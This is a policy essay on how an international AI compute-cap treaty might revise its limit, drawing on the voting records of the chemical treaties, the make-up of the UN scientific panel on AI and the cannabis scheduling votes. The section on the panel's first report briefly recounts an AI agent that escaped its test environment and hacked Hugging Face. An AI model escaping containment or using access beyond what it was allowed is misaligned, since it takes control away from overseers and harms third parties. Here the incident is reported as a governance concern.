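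Both treaties took effect in 2004. Their conferences have met together since 2013, usually every two years, and most countries send delegates to both. The United States belongs to neither treaty but attends as an observer.

### Two committees of government experts

Each treaty has a committee that examines chemicals before the conference of states decides on them. Governments designate the experts, and the conference appoints them with a fair spread across regions. The Stockholm committee consists of experts in assessing or managing chemicals, according to the treaty text in Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001). It had 31 members in 2011, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2011* (2011). The Rotterdam committee consists of experts in managing chemicals, with a balance between developed and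 developing countries.

Both committees must try to reach consensus on their recommendations about chemicals. If they fail, two thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a recommendation, so a single expert cannot block it.

The committees do different work, though. Under Stockholm, any party can propose a chemical. The committee screens it against written criteria, studies whether it is harmful enough to justify global action, and then evaluates possible controls. The treaty prohibits the committee from dropping a proposal merely because the science is not fully certain. The process can be slow. The committee spent ten years reviewing short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, before recommending controls on them.

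The Rotterdam committee normally starts work only after governments in two different regions have reported banning or severely restricting a chemical. It then checks whether their decisions met the treaty's criteria, and often finds that they did not. At a recent meeting the committee reviewed 35 reports of national restrictions on 18 pesticides, and many failed because the government had not evaluated the risks under conditions in its own country, according to IISD's *CRC 21 Advances Work on Pesticides Amid Evolving HHPs Governance Landscape*.

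Governments can also disrupt the committees by failing to fill them. In 2025 the central and eastern European countries could not agree on nominees for either committee. Neither conference had a quorum to resolve the dispute, so the region supplied no new experts. An AI treaty could let the other members choose from a region's qualified candidates if the region misses a deadline.

### Three quarters or everyone

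The Stockholm conference must also seek consensus before it lists a chemical. If it cannot reach consensus, three quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt the listing as a last resort, under the voting rule in Article 21 that Article 22 applies to listings. The Rotterdam conference cannot fall back on a vote, because Article 22 of its treaty requires it to decide on new listings "by consensus" ("The World and Japan" Database, *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals*, 1998).

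| | Stockholm | Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| What a listing requires | Eliminating or restricting the chemical | Sharing information and respecting import decisions |
| Committee's vote | Consensus, then two thirds | Consensus, then two thirds |
| Conference's vote on a listing | Consensus, then three quarters | Consensus only |
| Right to refuse a listing once adopted | Yes, within a year | No |
| Conference's vote on the committee's criteria | Consensus only | Consensus, then three quarters |
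| Default outcome | Chemical stays off the list | Chemical stays off the list |

The two conventions require consensus for different decisions. Stockholm's parties need it to change the scientific criteria, but a majority can apply those criteria to a chemical. Rotterdam's parties can change the criteria by a three-quarters vote, as the Rotterdam Convention's *Amendments* confirms, but one government can prevent the conference from listing a chemical that meets them.

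Stockholm's arrangement seems better for a compute cap. If governments had to approve the method unanimously but could vote on each cap, a temporary majority could not rewrite the method to suit itself.

### The vote on pentachlorophenol

In 2014, the Stockholm committee recommended listing pentachlorophenol, with an exemption for utility poles and their cross-arms. At the 2015 conference, India questioned the science behind the recommendation, although it had taken part in the committee's work. Naming an expert to a committee evidently does not bind a government to the committee's findings.

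India also wanted an exemption of at least ten years for using the preservative in fibreboard and particle board, according to *UN Negotiators Eschew Consensus to Ban Toxic Chemical, Adopt E-Waste Guidelines* (2015). The others refused, and Switzerland called for a vote. The vote was the treaty's first (Council of the European Union, 2015).

EnviroNews Nigeria published two different counts of the vote. *Toxic pesticide pentachlorophenol banned globally* gives 94 countries in favour and two against, while *Triple Cops* gives 90 in favour, two against and eight abstentions. On either count, the listing would have passed easily even if abstentions had been treated as votes against. According to UNEP, 155 parties had valid credentials at the meeting, so more than a third of them did not take part in the vote.

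The possibility of a vote may have mattered in other cases too. In 2025 Russia opposed listing a group of long-chain fluorinated chemicals that repel water and grease, and called for more research into safer alternatives (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). The conference listed them anyway. Russia may have given way because it expected to lose a vote, or because it planned not to be bound by the listing.

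### Twenty years of argument over chrysotile

By 2006, the Rotterdam committee had recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos, a mineral fibre used in building materials. The conference agreed that year that chrysotile met all the criteria for listing, but it is still not on the list.

In 2011 Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam objected to listing chrysotile, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Canada and Kazakhstan exported it. Defenders of chrysotile have long argued that workers can use it safely with proper precautions, but medical specialists dispute that. One of them, Thomas Kraus, called the 2017 failure to list it, the third since 2011, a "catastrophe" in Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*.

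Liability Risk and Insurance's *Rotterdam Convention again fails to list chrysotile asbestos as hazardous* counted six failures to list chrysotile, which matches the six conferences from 2006 to 2017. The four conferences since then bring the total to ten. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), six governments opposed the listing in May 2025, and the conference put chrysotile on the agenda for its next meeting.

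The governments accepted in 2006 that chrysotile met the criteria, so a lack of scientific evidence cannot explain this dispute. Opponents could block the listing without reopening that finding, simply by withholding their consent at each conference, and they did not all have to be the same countries each time.

A state could block a lower compute cap in the same way, without having to produce a rival estimate of g.

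### Counting the listings

The recent results of the two treaties look very different:

| Year | Stockholm: listed, out of those recommended | Rotterdam: listed, out of those recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 7 |
| 2023 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 7 |
| 2025 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 |

The Rotterdam column counts some chemicals more than once, because a blocked chemical usually comes up again at the next conference. The 24 decisions concerned 13 chemicals and pesticide formulations. Five are now on the list, and the other eight, including mercury, methyl bromide and the weedkiller paraquat, are still pending.

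Stockholm's parties have added 25 chemicals or groups of chemicals to the original twelve: eleven between 2009 and 2013, three in 2015, and eleven more by 2025. Rotterdam's list grew from 39 chemicals in 2006 to 56 in 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Consensus therefore allowed many listings, and failed mostly for chemicals that some member still wanted to sell or use.

Some blocked chemicals are eventually listed. The conference agreed in 2015 that a concentrated form of the insecticide fenthion met the criteria, and listed it ten years later with every party in support. Waiting that long might be acceptable for a trade list, but not for a compute cap.

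Opponents of listing a chemical often cite trade. Uruguay and Venezuela argued in 2025 that listing paraquat would hinder trade, according to Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos as countries resist transparency*. Several developing countries also worried that private certification schemes use the Rotterdam list to decide which pesticides farmers may not use, so a listing could work like a ban even though the treaty does not require one. Observers replied that the main schemes already treated the disputed chemicals as hazardous.

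### Attempts to get around the veto

In 2023 a group of countries, led at first by Switzerland, Mali and Australia, tried to limit the damage from Rotterdam's consensus rule by proposing a new annex for chemicals that met the criteria but had failed to win consensus. Countries that ratified the change would apply prior informed consent to these chemicals among themselves, and opponents could stay out.

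The proposal needed three quarters of the votes because it would have amended the treaty, and it narrowly failed. The governments that had just blocked chrysotile voted against it, along with 15 others, according to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *UN Convention Defiled*. The American observer, Karissa Kovner, had no vote but spoke against the proposal, warning of "setting a troubling precedent".

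This reform was modest, since no country would have had to accept a new listing against its will. Some governments that had not blocked chrysotile still opposed the reform, perhaps to keep a veto over chemicals that mattered to them. A compute treaty that began with a consensus rule might be just as hard to change later, even if most members came to regret the rule.

In 2025 governments considered milder changes. Brazil wanted a permanent committee on the treaty's effectiveness, but the European Union opposed creating another body. Others pointed out that the expert committee already worked well and that the trouble began when governments blocked its advice. Kazakhstan proposed, then withdrew, a rule letting the conference drop an item it had failed to complete after three ordinary meetings, which could have removed chrysotile from the agenda. The parties settled on giving committee members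 extra training and collecting more information, neither of which affected the veto.

### How much the voting rule explains

The Stockholm conference lists more of the chemicals its experts recommend than the Rotterdam conference does, even though Stockholm listings should attract more opposition, because a government has more to lose from a ban than from a duty to share information. This suggests that the option to vote helps.

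The pesticide chlorpyrifos provides the closest comparison. On 4 May 2025, the Stockholm conference agreed to eliminate it, with exemptions. Four days later, in the same city, the Rotterdam conference failed to agree even on listing it for prior informed consent. Russia opposed that listing and denied that chlorpyrifos met the criteria. Both conferences considered the same chemical, with many of the same delegates, so differences between chemicals cannot explain the different outcomes.

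The exemptions might, however. Under Stockholm, governments that depended on chlorpyrifos won permission to keep using it for a limited time against locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks, termites and certain crop pests. Some delegates complained that these late requests bypassed the expert committee's review. The same conference also let manufacturers use medium-chain chlorinated paraffins in paints and coatings for ammunition until 2041. Rotterdam's parties have less to trade, because its listings do not impose bans and so there is nothing to exempt a country from.

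If an AI conference used exemptions to win agreement in the same way, experts could at least assess every request before the vote, to keep delegates from inventing new ones in the final days.

Stockholm parties' right to stay outside a listing further complicates the comparison. A party has a year to notify the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary, that it cannot accept a new listing. It can also declare when it joins that no new listing will bind it until it ratifies that listing. India could therefore lose the vote on pentachlorophenol without having to ban it.

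A party can remain outside a listing for many years. Listings that the conference adopted between 2011 and 2019 took effect for Canada only on 1 August 2022, up to eleven years after their adoption, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to Annexes A and C of the Stockholm Convention* (2022).

Rotterdam's parties have no such right to opt out. A new listing binds all of them on the date the conference chooses, so a government that does not want the duties has to block the listing for everyone. Some of Rotterdam's deadlock may come from the lack of an opt-out rather than from the consensus rule alone. An opt-out might have persuaded a few opponents to let a listing pass, but it would not have satisfied exporters who feared that other countries would use the listing to refuse their products.

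The committees' procedures may also matter. By the time a chemical reaches the Stockholm conference, experts have studied its risks and possible controls over several years, and governments have had repeated chances to comment. Weak or contentious proposals may never reach the conference. The Rotterdam committee can recommend a chemical based on two national decisions, so other governments may feel less committed to the result.

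A comparison within the Stockholm Convention avoids many of these problems. The parties can vote on listings and treaty amendments, but at every conference since the first they have put off deciding whether to allow votes on other matters of substance. They also spent from the first conference until 2023 trying to agree on a procedure for dealing with countries that break the rules. Over the same period, they listed more than twenty chemicals. Governments may dislike supervision more than new bans, but the parties also could not outvote opponents of the compliance procedure the way they had outvoted India.

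The evidence suggests that a conference adopts more of its experts' recommendations when it can vote and its members can refuse the result than when it needs everyone's consent. It does not establish that a majority could make a powerful state obey.

A chemical ban is still useful when some countries refuse it, because each country that stops making a pollutant reduces the total. Refusals would weaken a compute cap much more. If the states that refused hosted the largest data centres, the cap would mainly restrain countries that had no plans to exceed it.

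Stockholm's timetable is also slower than the Montreal Protocol's. The secretariat must circulate a proposed listing six months before the conference, and the listing takes effect a year after the official notice of its adoption. A compute treaty that borrowed Stockholm's voting rule would therefore need a much shorter timetable, and it could not let the states with the largest data centres opt out.

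## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Governments choose the experts on the Stockholm and Rotterdam committees and can reject their recommendations. The 40 members of the United Nations (UN) Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by contrast, do not represent their countries, and no government approves what they write. Of existing AI bodies, it is the closest to the independent scientific panel that a compute treaty might need, although its mandate does not mention limits on compute.

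### What the resolution provides

The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN member states have a vote, created the panel on 26 August 2025. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (A/RES/79/325, 2025), gives panel members three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, such as a university or company, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date.

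The panel writes one report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. These must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they draw on existing research. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The co-chairs present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and others discuss AI but do not make binding rules.

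The panel may not study military AI, a restriction that negotiators tightened during drafting. In the second revised draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the earlier commitments the resolution built on. By the fourth draft, it applied to the panel's own activities. A compute cap could not exempt military AI in the same way, because a defence ministry can train a dangerous model as easily as a company can, and the same general-purpose model may have civilian and military uses.

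### How far from governments

Negotiators disagreed about how independent of governments the panel should be, as Oweke recounts in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on its administration and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence over the panel.

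A country with few AI researchers had good reason to want a channel for influencing which questions the panel studied, since it would otherwise have little say. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a design that would have provided one, with a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, and four working groups. But member states could also have used the council to bargain over the findings.

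The final resolution does not create a council. Governments can nominate candidates, but the UN Secretary-General recommends the list of members. The co-chairs hear governments' views in the Assembly up to twice a year. The developing countries said they had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

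Negotiators agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies and of UN agencies, which compete for donors and control over AI policy. Governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone, so they asked for support from across the UN system. The office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies.

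### More than 2,600 candidates and one vote

That office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates with the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, according to AP. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 of them, or about 1.5%, compared with about 18% at the IPCC.

The Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and the other 72 members recorded no vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

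The United States had requested the vote. Its representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. AP reported that she also said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that she criticised the selection as "non-transparent".

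The complaint about authority is hard to reconcile with the panel's mandate, since its reports are not binding. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because the resolution required an open call with published criteria but did not require Guterres to explain why he preferred one candidate to another.

Less than six months earlier, the United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote. It could have demanded a vote and opposed the panel, as it did with another resolution at the same meeting, where it was the only country to vote against. The Trump administration was in office on both dates. A compute treaty could not assume that a government would keep supporting a scientific panel just because it had agreed to create one.

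Ukraine supported the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia. Its representative said that Neznamov's close links with Russian institutions, including a management post at a leading state-owned bank, suggested a conflict of interest. The panel's official membership list, *Panel Members*, lists him as a managing director at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

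The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against Neznamov without also voting against 39 other people. A treaty could allow separate votes on disputed candidates, but governments might then vote to keep out scientists whose findings they disliked. It would be safer to let an ethics committee decide whether a candidate had a disqualifying interest.

### Members from industry

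The 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and the other 34 countries have one. This spread is much more even than the IPCC's.

But nationality is a poor guide to where members work. Four have their main jobs at large American technology companies, although none of them represents the United States on the list:

| Member | Listed country | Employer |
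|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft |
| Joëlle Barral | France | Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Meta |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Salesforce |

Four more members, listed for Iran, Latvia, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis, are professors at American universities. The panel therefore has two Americans but at least ten members who work for American institutions. To limit one country's influence, a treaty would have to count members by their employer's country as well as by their nationality.

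The limit of two members per affiliation also does little to curb an industry's influence. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce could each have had two members, for a total of eight. That would matter more for a compute cap than for a general report, because a cap could restrict several of these companies' training runs at once.

The European Union has a stricter rule for a scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act. The panel's experts should be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). The same rule would have excluded all four UN panel members who work for American technology companies. The UN panel would then have lost some of its most direct knowledge of how companies develop AI, though those members may not be free to share their employers' secrets.

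The rest of the panel includes many computer scientists, a philosopher, an expert on children's rights online and a physicist who measures space radiation. This breadth suits a report on how AI affects society. But to estimate algorithmic efficiency, the panel would need a working group of the few members who understand large training runs, with help from outside experts. The resolution lets the panel consult such experts informally.

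### Agreement without a published rule

The founding resolution does not explain how the panel should make decisions. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague text. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to work out the rules themselves while preparing the first report with colleagues who mostly meet online. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets the rules.

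After the February vote, Britain urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. Five months later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, still found no account of how the panel decided what to write when its members disagreed. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she was not criticising it as an opponent.

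The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its preliminary report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National. A single member therefore has no formal veto, but readers cannot tell how many objections would keep a finding out or which findings some members rejected.

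This caution would make it harder to estimate g. Published estimates differ so widely that a panel reporting only what nearly everyone accepted might say little more than that algorithmic efficiency is improving. The need for consensus could therefore lead scientists to leave out an inconvenient number even if no government asked them to.

The panel could publish its members' separate estimates instead. Suppose eleven experts each gave a value for g, ranging from 2 to 12 with a median of 5. The median would imply cutting a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 2 × 10^23 after a year, while the lowest and highest estimates would imply cutting it to 5 × 10^23 and about 8 × 10^22. A review body would then have a usable number and see how much the experts disagreed. Tucker and colleagues similarly propose that the panel's reports should explain each competing position and how strong the evidence for it is.

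Tucker and colleagues also want to know more about the members' interests and the panel's funding. Candidates had to disclose their interests, but the preliminary report contained no individual declarations. It named the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without stating how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues do not claim that anyone has influenced the findings improperly. They recommend public declarations of interests, a permanent committee on conflicts of interest, and rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion. For a panel estimating g, such rules could keep Meta's employee out of a decision on whether to exclude Meta's LLaMA 3.1 from the average.

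### From appointment to first report

The panel has worked quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | General Assembly appoints the members |
| 3 March 2026 | First meeting |
| 1 July 2026 | Preliminary report |
| 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face |
| 21 September 2026 | Brief on the breach |
| May 2027 | Next annual report due |

The panel finished its preliminary report less than five months after its members were appointed, a small fraction of an IPCC cycle. It had to finish in time for the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. The report covered seven fields, from AI science to child safety, and the panel promised a fuller one the following year. The first members had no rules, drafts or past estimates to build on, so a panel that already had a method could probably update a single number much faster.

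A better test of the panel's speed came days after the Dialogue, when an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and tools (OECD, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, 2026). The panel published its brief on the breach ten weeks later, saving time by releasing an "advance unedited version" before world leaders met in New York. At a g of 6, developers would have got about 1.4 times as much from the same compute by then, so even this pace would leave a cap somewhat out of date.

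The panel also concluded in the brief that stopping the breach did not mean people could reliably control more capable agents (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, 2026). It separated what had happened from what might happen later, and did not predict a severe loss of control. The scientists on a compute body would similarly need to separate measured gains in efficiency from forecasts of a breakthrough.

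The briefs are faster to produce than the annual reports but receive less scientific scrutiny, as Oweke points out. An error in a brief might mislead readers until the next report, but an error in a rushed estimate of g could stop lawful training runs or permit dangerous ones. A treaty could let a fast estimate lower the cap temporarily and require a full review within a few months.

### New calls for an international body

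Interest in international oversight has grown since the brief. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that the UN Security Council held a briefing on AI in September, where Bengio was the only speaker from neither a government nor the industry. It also reports that Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed an international agency to oversee the most advanced AI.

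Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) noted that in October Bengio joined around 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. He is free to do this as an individual, but the panel he helps lead could not have prescribed such a policy. A government that disliked the panel's findings could use his campaigning to question his neutrality. Members of a body that revises compute limits might therefore have to stay out of public campaigns about those limits while they serve.

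On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The organisers had not intended to negotiate formal rules there (Goldberg, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor would have to pursue the idea (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

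### Measuring without access

The panel is best suited to measuring, one of the three jobs in revising a cap. It would need only a brief to compare the published estimates of g, explain why they differ and judge which ones fit a treaty's purpose. Several of the best-known estimates come from one group, so the panel could also ask scientists outside that group to check them.

The panel has no right to see a company's training records, so it could review every public study and still miss the most important training runs. It acknowledges the same weakness in safety testing, where developers know far more about their systems than outsiders do and government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel still relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, without explaining how it corrected for possible bias.

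A treaty could give the panel access to confidential data, but some of its current members work for rival companies. The treaty's permanent staff could instead hold the data and give the panel combined figures that do not identify any company.

The panel also has no mandate to recommend a cap. It "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to Global Issues' *Putting humans at the centre* (2026). It could perhaps publish a conditional statement, for example that if g is 5, a cap would have to fall by 80% in a year to keep restraining the same ability. That would be a calculation, and governments would decide whether to hold ability constant. But a government that opposed the cut might call the statement a recommendation.

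The EU's scientific panel has a clearer role. Its tasks include advising on which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, according to a call for candidates from the European Commission. The panel can adopt its own rules of procedure by a simple majority, and those rules must cover voting, according to the Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025). A compute treaty could copy both features so that its scientists would know what to deliver and how to decide when they disagreed.

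Changing the UN panel's mandate would not win over the United States, which has about three quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Two American professors sit on the panel, but they cannot make commitments for their government. Without American cooperation, the panel would have trouble getting data on the training runs that matter most, and a cap based on its advice would not be enforced where most of those runs take place. China voted for the panel, but its representative wanted the panel to focus on helping countries build their own AI capacity, so the vote is not evidence that China supports limits on training.

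### The value and cost of distance

The argument for keeping governments out is that the panel can then publish findings they might otherwise remove. The secretariat does not direct the UN panel's scientific work, and the panel's findings do not need UN approval. The panel named the United States and China when it described who controls most AI computing power. Neither government could delete that sentence, whereas delegates deleted the income figures from the IPCC's 2014 summary. The panel also wrote that there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions. An estimate of g from such a panel would be more believable than one negotiated by delegates, especially in countries without their own data.

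Yet a government can ignore findings it never agreed to. No country has to respond to the panel's reports or explain why it disagrees with them, and the United States has already declared the panel outside the UN's authority. Oweke argues that scientists who are completely cut off from governments may produce work that policymakers cannot use, while too much government involvement damages the science. Even people who want strong oversight have questioned the panel's choice of subjects. Tucker and colleagues thought it gave too much space to catastrophic risks and too little to harms that AI already causes, an emphasis that matched the research interests of some prominent members.

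The United States approved the IPCC's summaries and later left the IPCC anyway, so government approval would not necessarily solve the problem. A treaty could preserve the panel's independence and make it harder to ignore by requiring governments to respond to its estimate in writing before a fixed date. The scientists would still have no control over the decision, but governments that wanted a higher cap than the estimate implied would have to publish their reasons.

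Governments also control the future of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate during a review in the session that begins in September 2027, well before the first members' terms end in February 2029. The panel's *Preliminary Report* page gives May 2027 as the date for the next annual report, so governments will probably have only one full report to judge the panel by.

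## Choosing between independent scientists, national delegates and permanent staff

The founders of a compute treaty could split the job of revising the cap among different kinds of people. In most existing bodies, different people take measurements, recommend changes and adopt them. The table compares these bodies and adds the international drug treaties, under which independent experts advise and states vote.

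| Body or draft | Who measures | Who recommends | Who adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Permanent staff | Permanent staff | The United States and China |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | National officials | National officials | All member states |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Permanent staff | Council of 41 states | All parties, by silence or at their Conference |
| IPCC | Independent scientists | Nobody | Governments approve summaries but set no limits |
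| IAEA (significant quantities) | Permanent staff and outside specialists | Outside specialists | The Agency, under a board of states |
| Montreal Protocol | Independent experts, many from industry | Any party, using the experts' assessments | All parties |
| Stockholm Convention | Government-designated experts | The same experts | All parties |
| Rotterdam Convention | National regulators | Government-designated experts | All parties |
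| UN scientific panel on AI | Independent scientists | Nobody | Nobody |
| Drug treaties | Staff of the World Health Organization | Independent experts | Commission of 53 states |

Wassenaar is the only one of these bodies where national officials do all three jobs. None of the bodies lets scientists change a binding rule on their own. The IAEA's outside specialists came closest, but their figures only guide inspections. Letting scientists set the cap in a compute treaty would therefore be new.

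### The World Health Organization's advice on cannabis

The drug treaties clearly separate advice from decisions. The World Health Organization (WHO) has an Expert Committee on Drug Dependence that assesses how harmful and addictive drugs are and whether they have medical uses. Its members serve unpaid and in a personal capacity, and WHO staff assemble the data for them, according to WHO's *Expert Committee on Drug Dependence*. The 53 states on the Commission on Narcotic Drugs then vote on the committee's proposals.

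Until 2020, cannabis was in both Schedule I and Schedule IV of the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs. Schedule I contains most of the drugs that the treaty controls strictly. Schedule IV singles out those that are especially dangerous and have little or no medical use, such as heroin. In January 2019, WHO sent the Commission on Narcotic Drugs eight recommendations on cannabis and related substances, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's press statement *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances*.

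The Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted on 2 December 2020. The vote counts come from its *Report on the reconvened sixty-third session* (2020). THC is the main intoxicating substance in cannabis, and cannabidiol is a non-intoxicating substance in the plant.

| Recommendation | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV | 27 | 25 | 1 | Adopted |
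| Add THC to Schedule I of the 1961 treaty | 23 | 28 | 2 | Rejected |
| Three further changes to complete the transfer of THC and similar chemicals from a 1971 treaty | – | – | – | No vote, because they depended on the previous one |
| Delete the separate entry for cannabis extracts and tinctures | 24 | 27 | 2 | Rejected |
| Add a footnote exempting cannabidiol products with at most 0.2% THC | 6 | 43 | 4 | Rejected |
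| Move certain THC medicines to a list with lighter controls | – | – | – | Rejected without a separate vote |

The states adopted one of the eight recommendations, by a margin of two votes. Only Australia, Ecuador and South Africa supported the experts in all four roll calls, while twenty states opposed them every time.

The adopted change had little practical effect because cannabis stayed in Schedule I, under all of that list's controls. The committee had found that cannabis can cause dependence and raise the risk of mental illness, but that it was less harmful than the other drugs in Schedule IV and could treat several conditions, including some forms of epilepsy.

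### Why the states said no

In October 2020, Russia, China and 24 other governments opposed any change to the lists. They argued that there was little solid evidence for one and that people might take it to mean cannabis was no longer harmful, and they doubted that many countries had the laboratories to apply the new rules, according to the Russian Mission in Vienna's *Joint Statement at the second intersessional meeting of the 63rd session* (2020). Fifteen of these governments had votes in the Commission. Russia had organised them behind a common position, according to the Transnational Institute's *UN green lights medicinal cannabis but fails to challenge colonial legacy*, and all fifteen voted against removing cannabis from Schedule IV.

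The bloc's votes do not explain the heaviest defeat, over a proposed footnote on cannabidiol. The committee had found no potential for abuse in the substance, which doctors use to treat severe childhood epilepsy. The United States agreed with the science but still voted against the footnote. Its delegation argued that cannabidiol was not under international control, and that a footnote exempting a whole category of products would amend the treaty without following the amendment procedure (*U.S. Explanation of Vote on Changes in the Scope of Control*, 2020).

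CND Blog's *CND 63rd Session Reconvened* (2020), an unofficial record of the meeting, reports that other governments gave different reasons. Britain thought 0.2% was the wrong limit and pointed out that it conflicted with British law. Canada voted for the footnote but suggested that WHO would win more support if it put the same advice in another legal form. Kenya claimed that the footnote would allow recreational use of the exempt products, although WHO had just told the meeting that the approved cannabidiol medicine showed no sign of abuse potential. Delegates explained their votes only after the voting had finished, so nobody could answer Kenya's claim in time to affect the result.

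The committee recommended placing THC under the same treaty as cannabis because people abuse the two in similar ways. The recommendation failed, even though European Union members said it would leave the level of control unchanged. The United States, Canada, Mexico and Uruguay voted against it, as did Russia and China.

These disagreements were only partly scientific. The Commission may also consider legal, social, economic and administrative effects, so a state could accept every medical finding and still vote no. A compute treaty would give states similar freedom unless it defined which parts of the advice they could reject. For instance, it could require them to accept the scientists' estimate of g and vote only on how strict the cap should be.

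Some of the defeats might also have been avoidable. If lawyers had worked with the committee on the footnote, they might have found a form the United States could support. Scientists on a compute body could avoid this problem by recommending a number within a procedure the treaty already laid down.

The Commission took 23 months to vote. According to UNODC, it postponed the decision twice and held several rounds of consultations. If the amount developers can get from the same compute triples each year (a g of 3), a delay that long under an unchanged cap would let them get about eight times as much.

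### When experts recommend no change

The Commission follows other advice more readily. In March 2026 it placed three new synthetic drugs under international control on the committee's recommendation (WHO, 2026). None of the three had a recognised medical use, so governments had no legitimate industry to defend. A lower compute cap would also tighten control, but it would restrict companies that some governments are keen to protect.

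The committee has more power when it recommends leaving a drug where it is. In late 2025 it advised keeping coca leaf, which people in the Andes chew and brew as tea, in Schedule I. The 1961 treaty requires a vote only on proposed changes and additions, according to *Coca Chronicles 5* by WOLA, an advocacy group that works on Latin America. The Commission therefore had nothing to vote on.

The Transnational Institute's *Coca review denouement* (2026), a submission to the Commission, called the experts' conclusion "disputable" and blamed defects in both WHO's review and the treaty system. The Institute campaigns for drug-policy reform, so it was not neutral. But its complaint shows that independent experts can also cause deadlock if nobody else has the right to put a proposal to the vote.

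The risk would be greater with a compute cap, which in effect loosens whenever experts advise leaving it unchanged. A compute treaty could let a group of states or the head of the staff propose a new cap when the scientists have not.

### Influence without instructions

An expert who serves in a personal capacity takes no instructions, but governments and employers have other ways to influence the result.

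Governments can choose independent experts who already agree with them. In 2025 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs decided to create a panel of 19 experts to suggest improvements to the drug-control system. UNODC's *Commission on Narcotic Drugs establishes expert panel* describes all of them as independent and acting in a personal capacity. Yet according to a presentation by the Commission on Narcotic Drugs (2025), the Commission, a body of states, selects ten of the 19, two from each regional group. Those ten could all be honest and still share the outlook of the governments that chose them.

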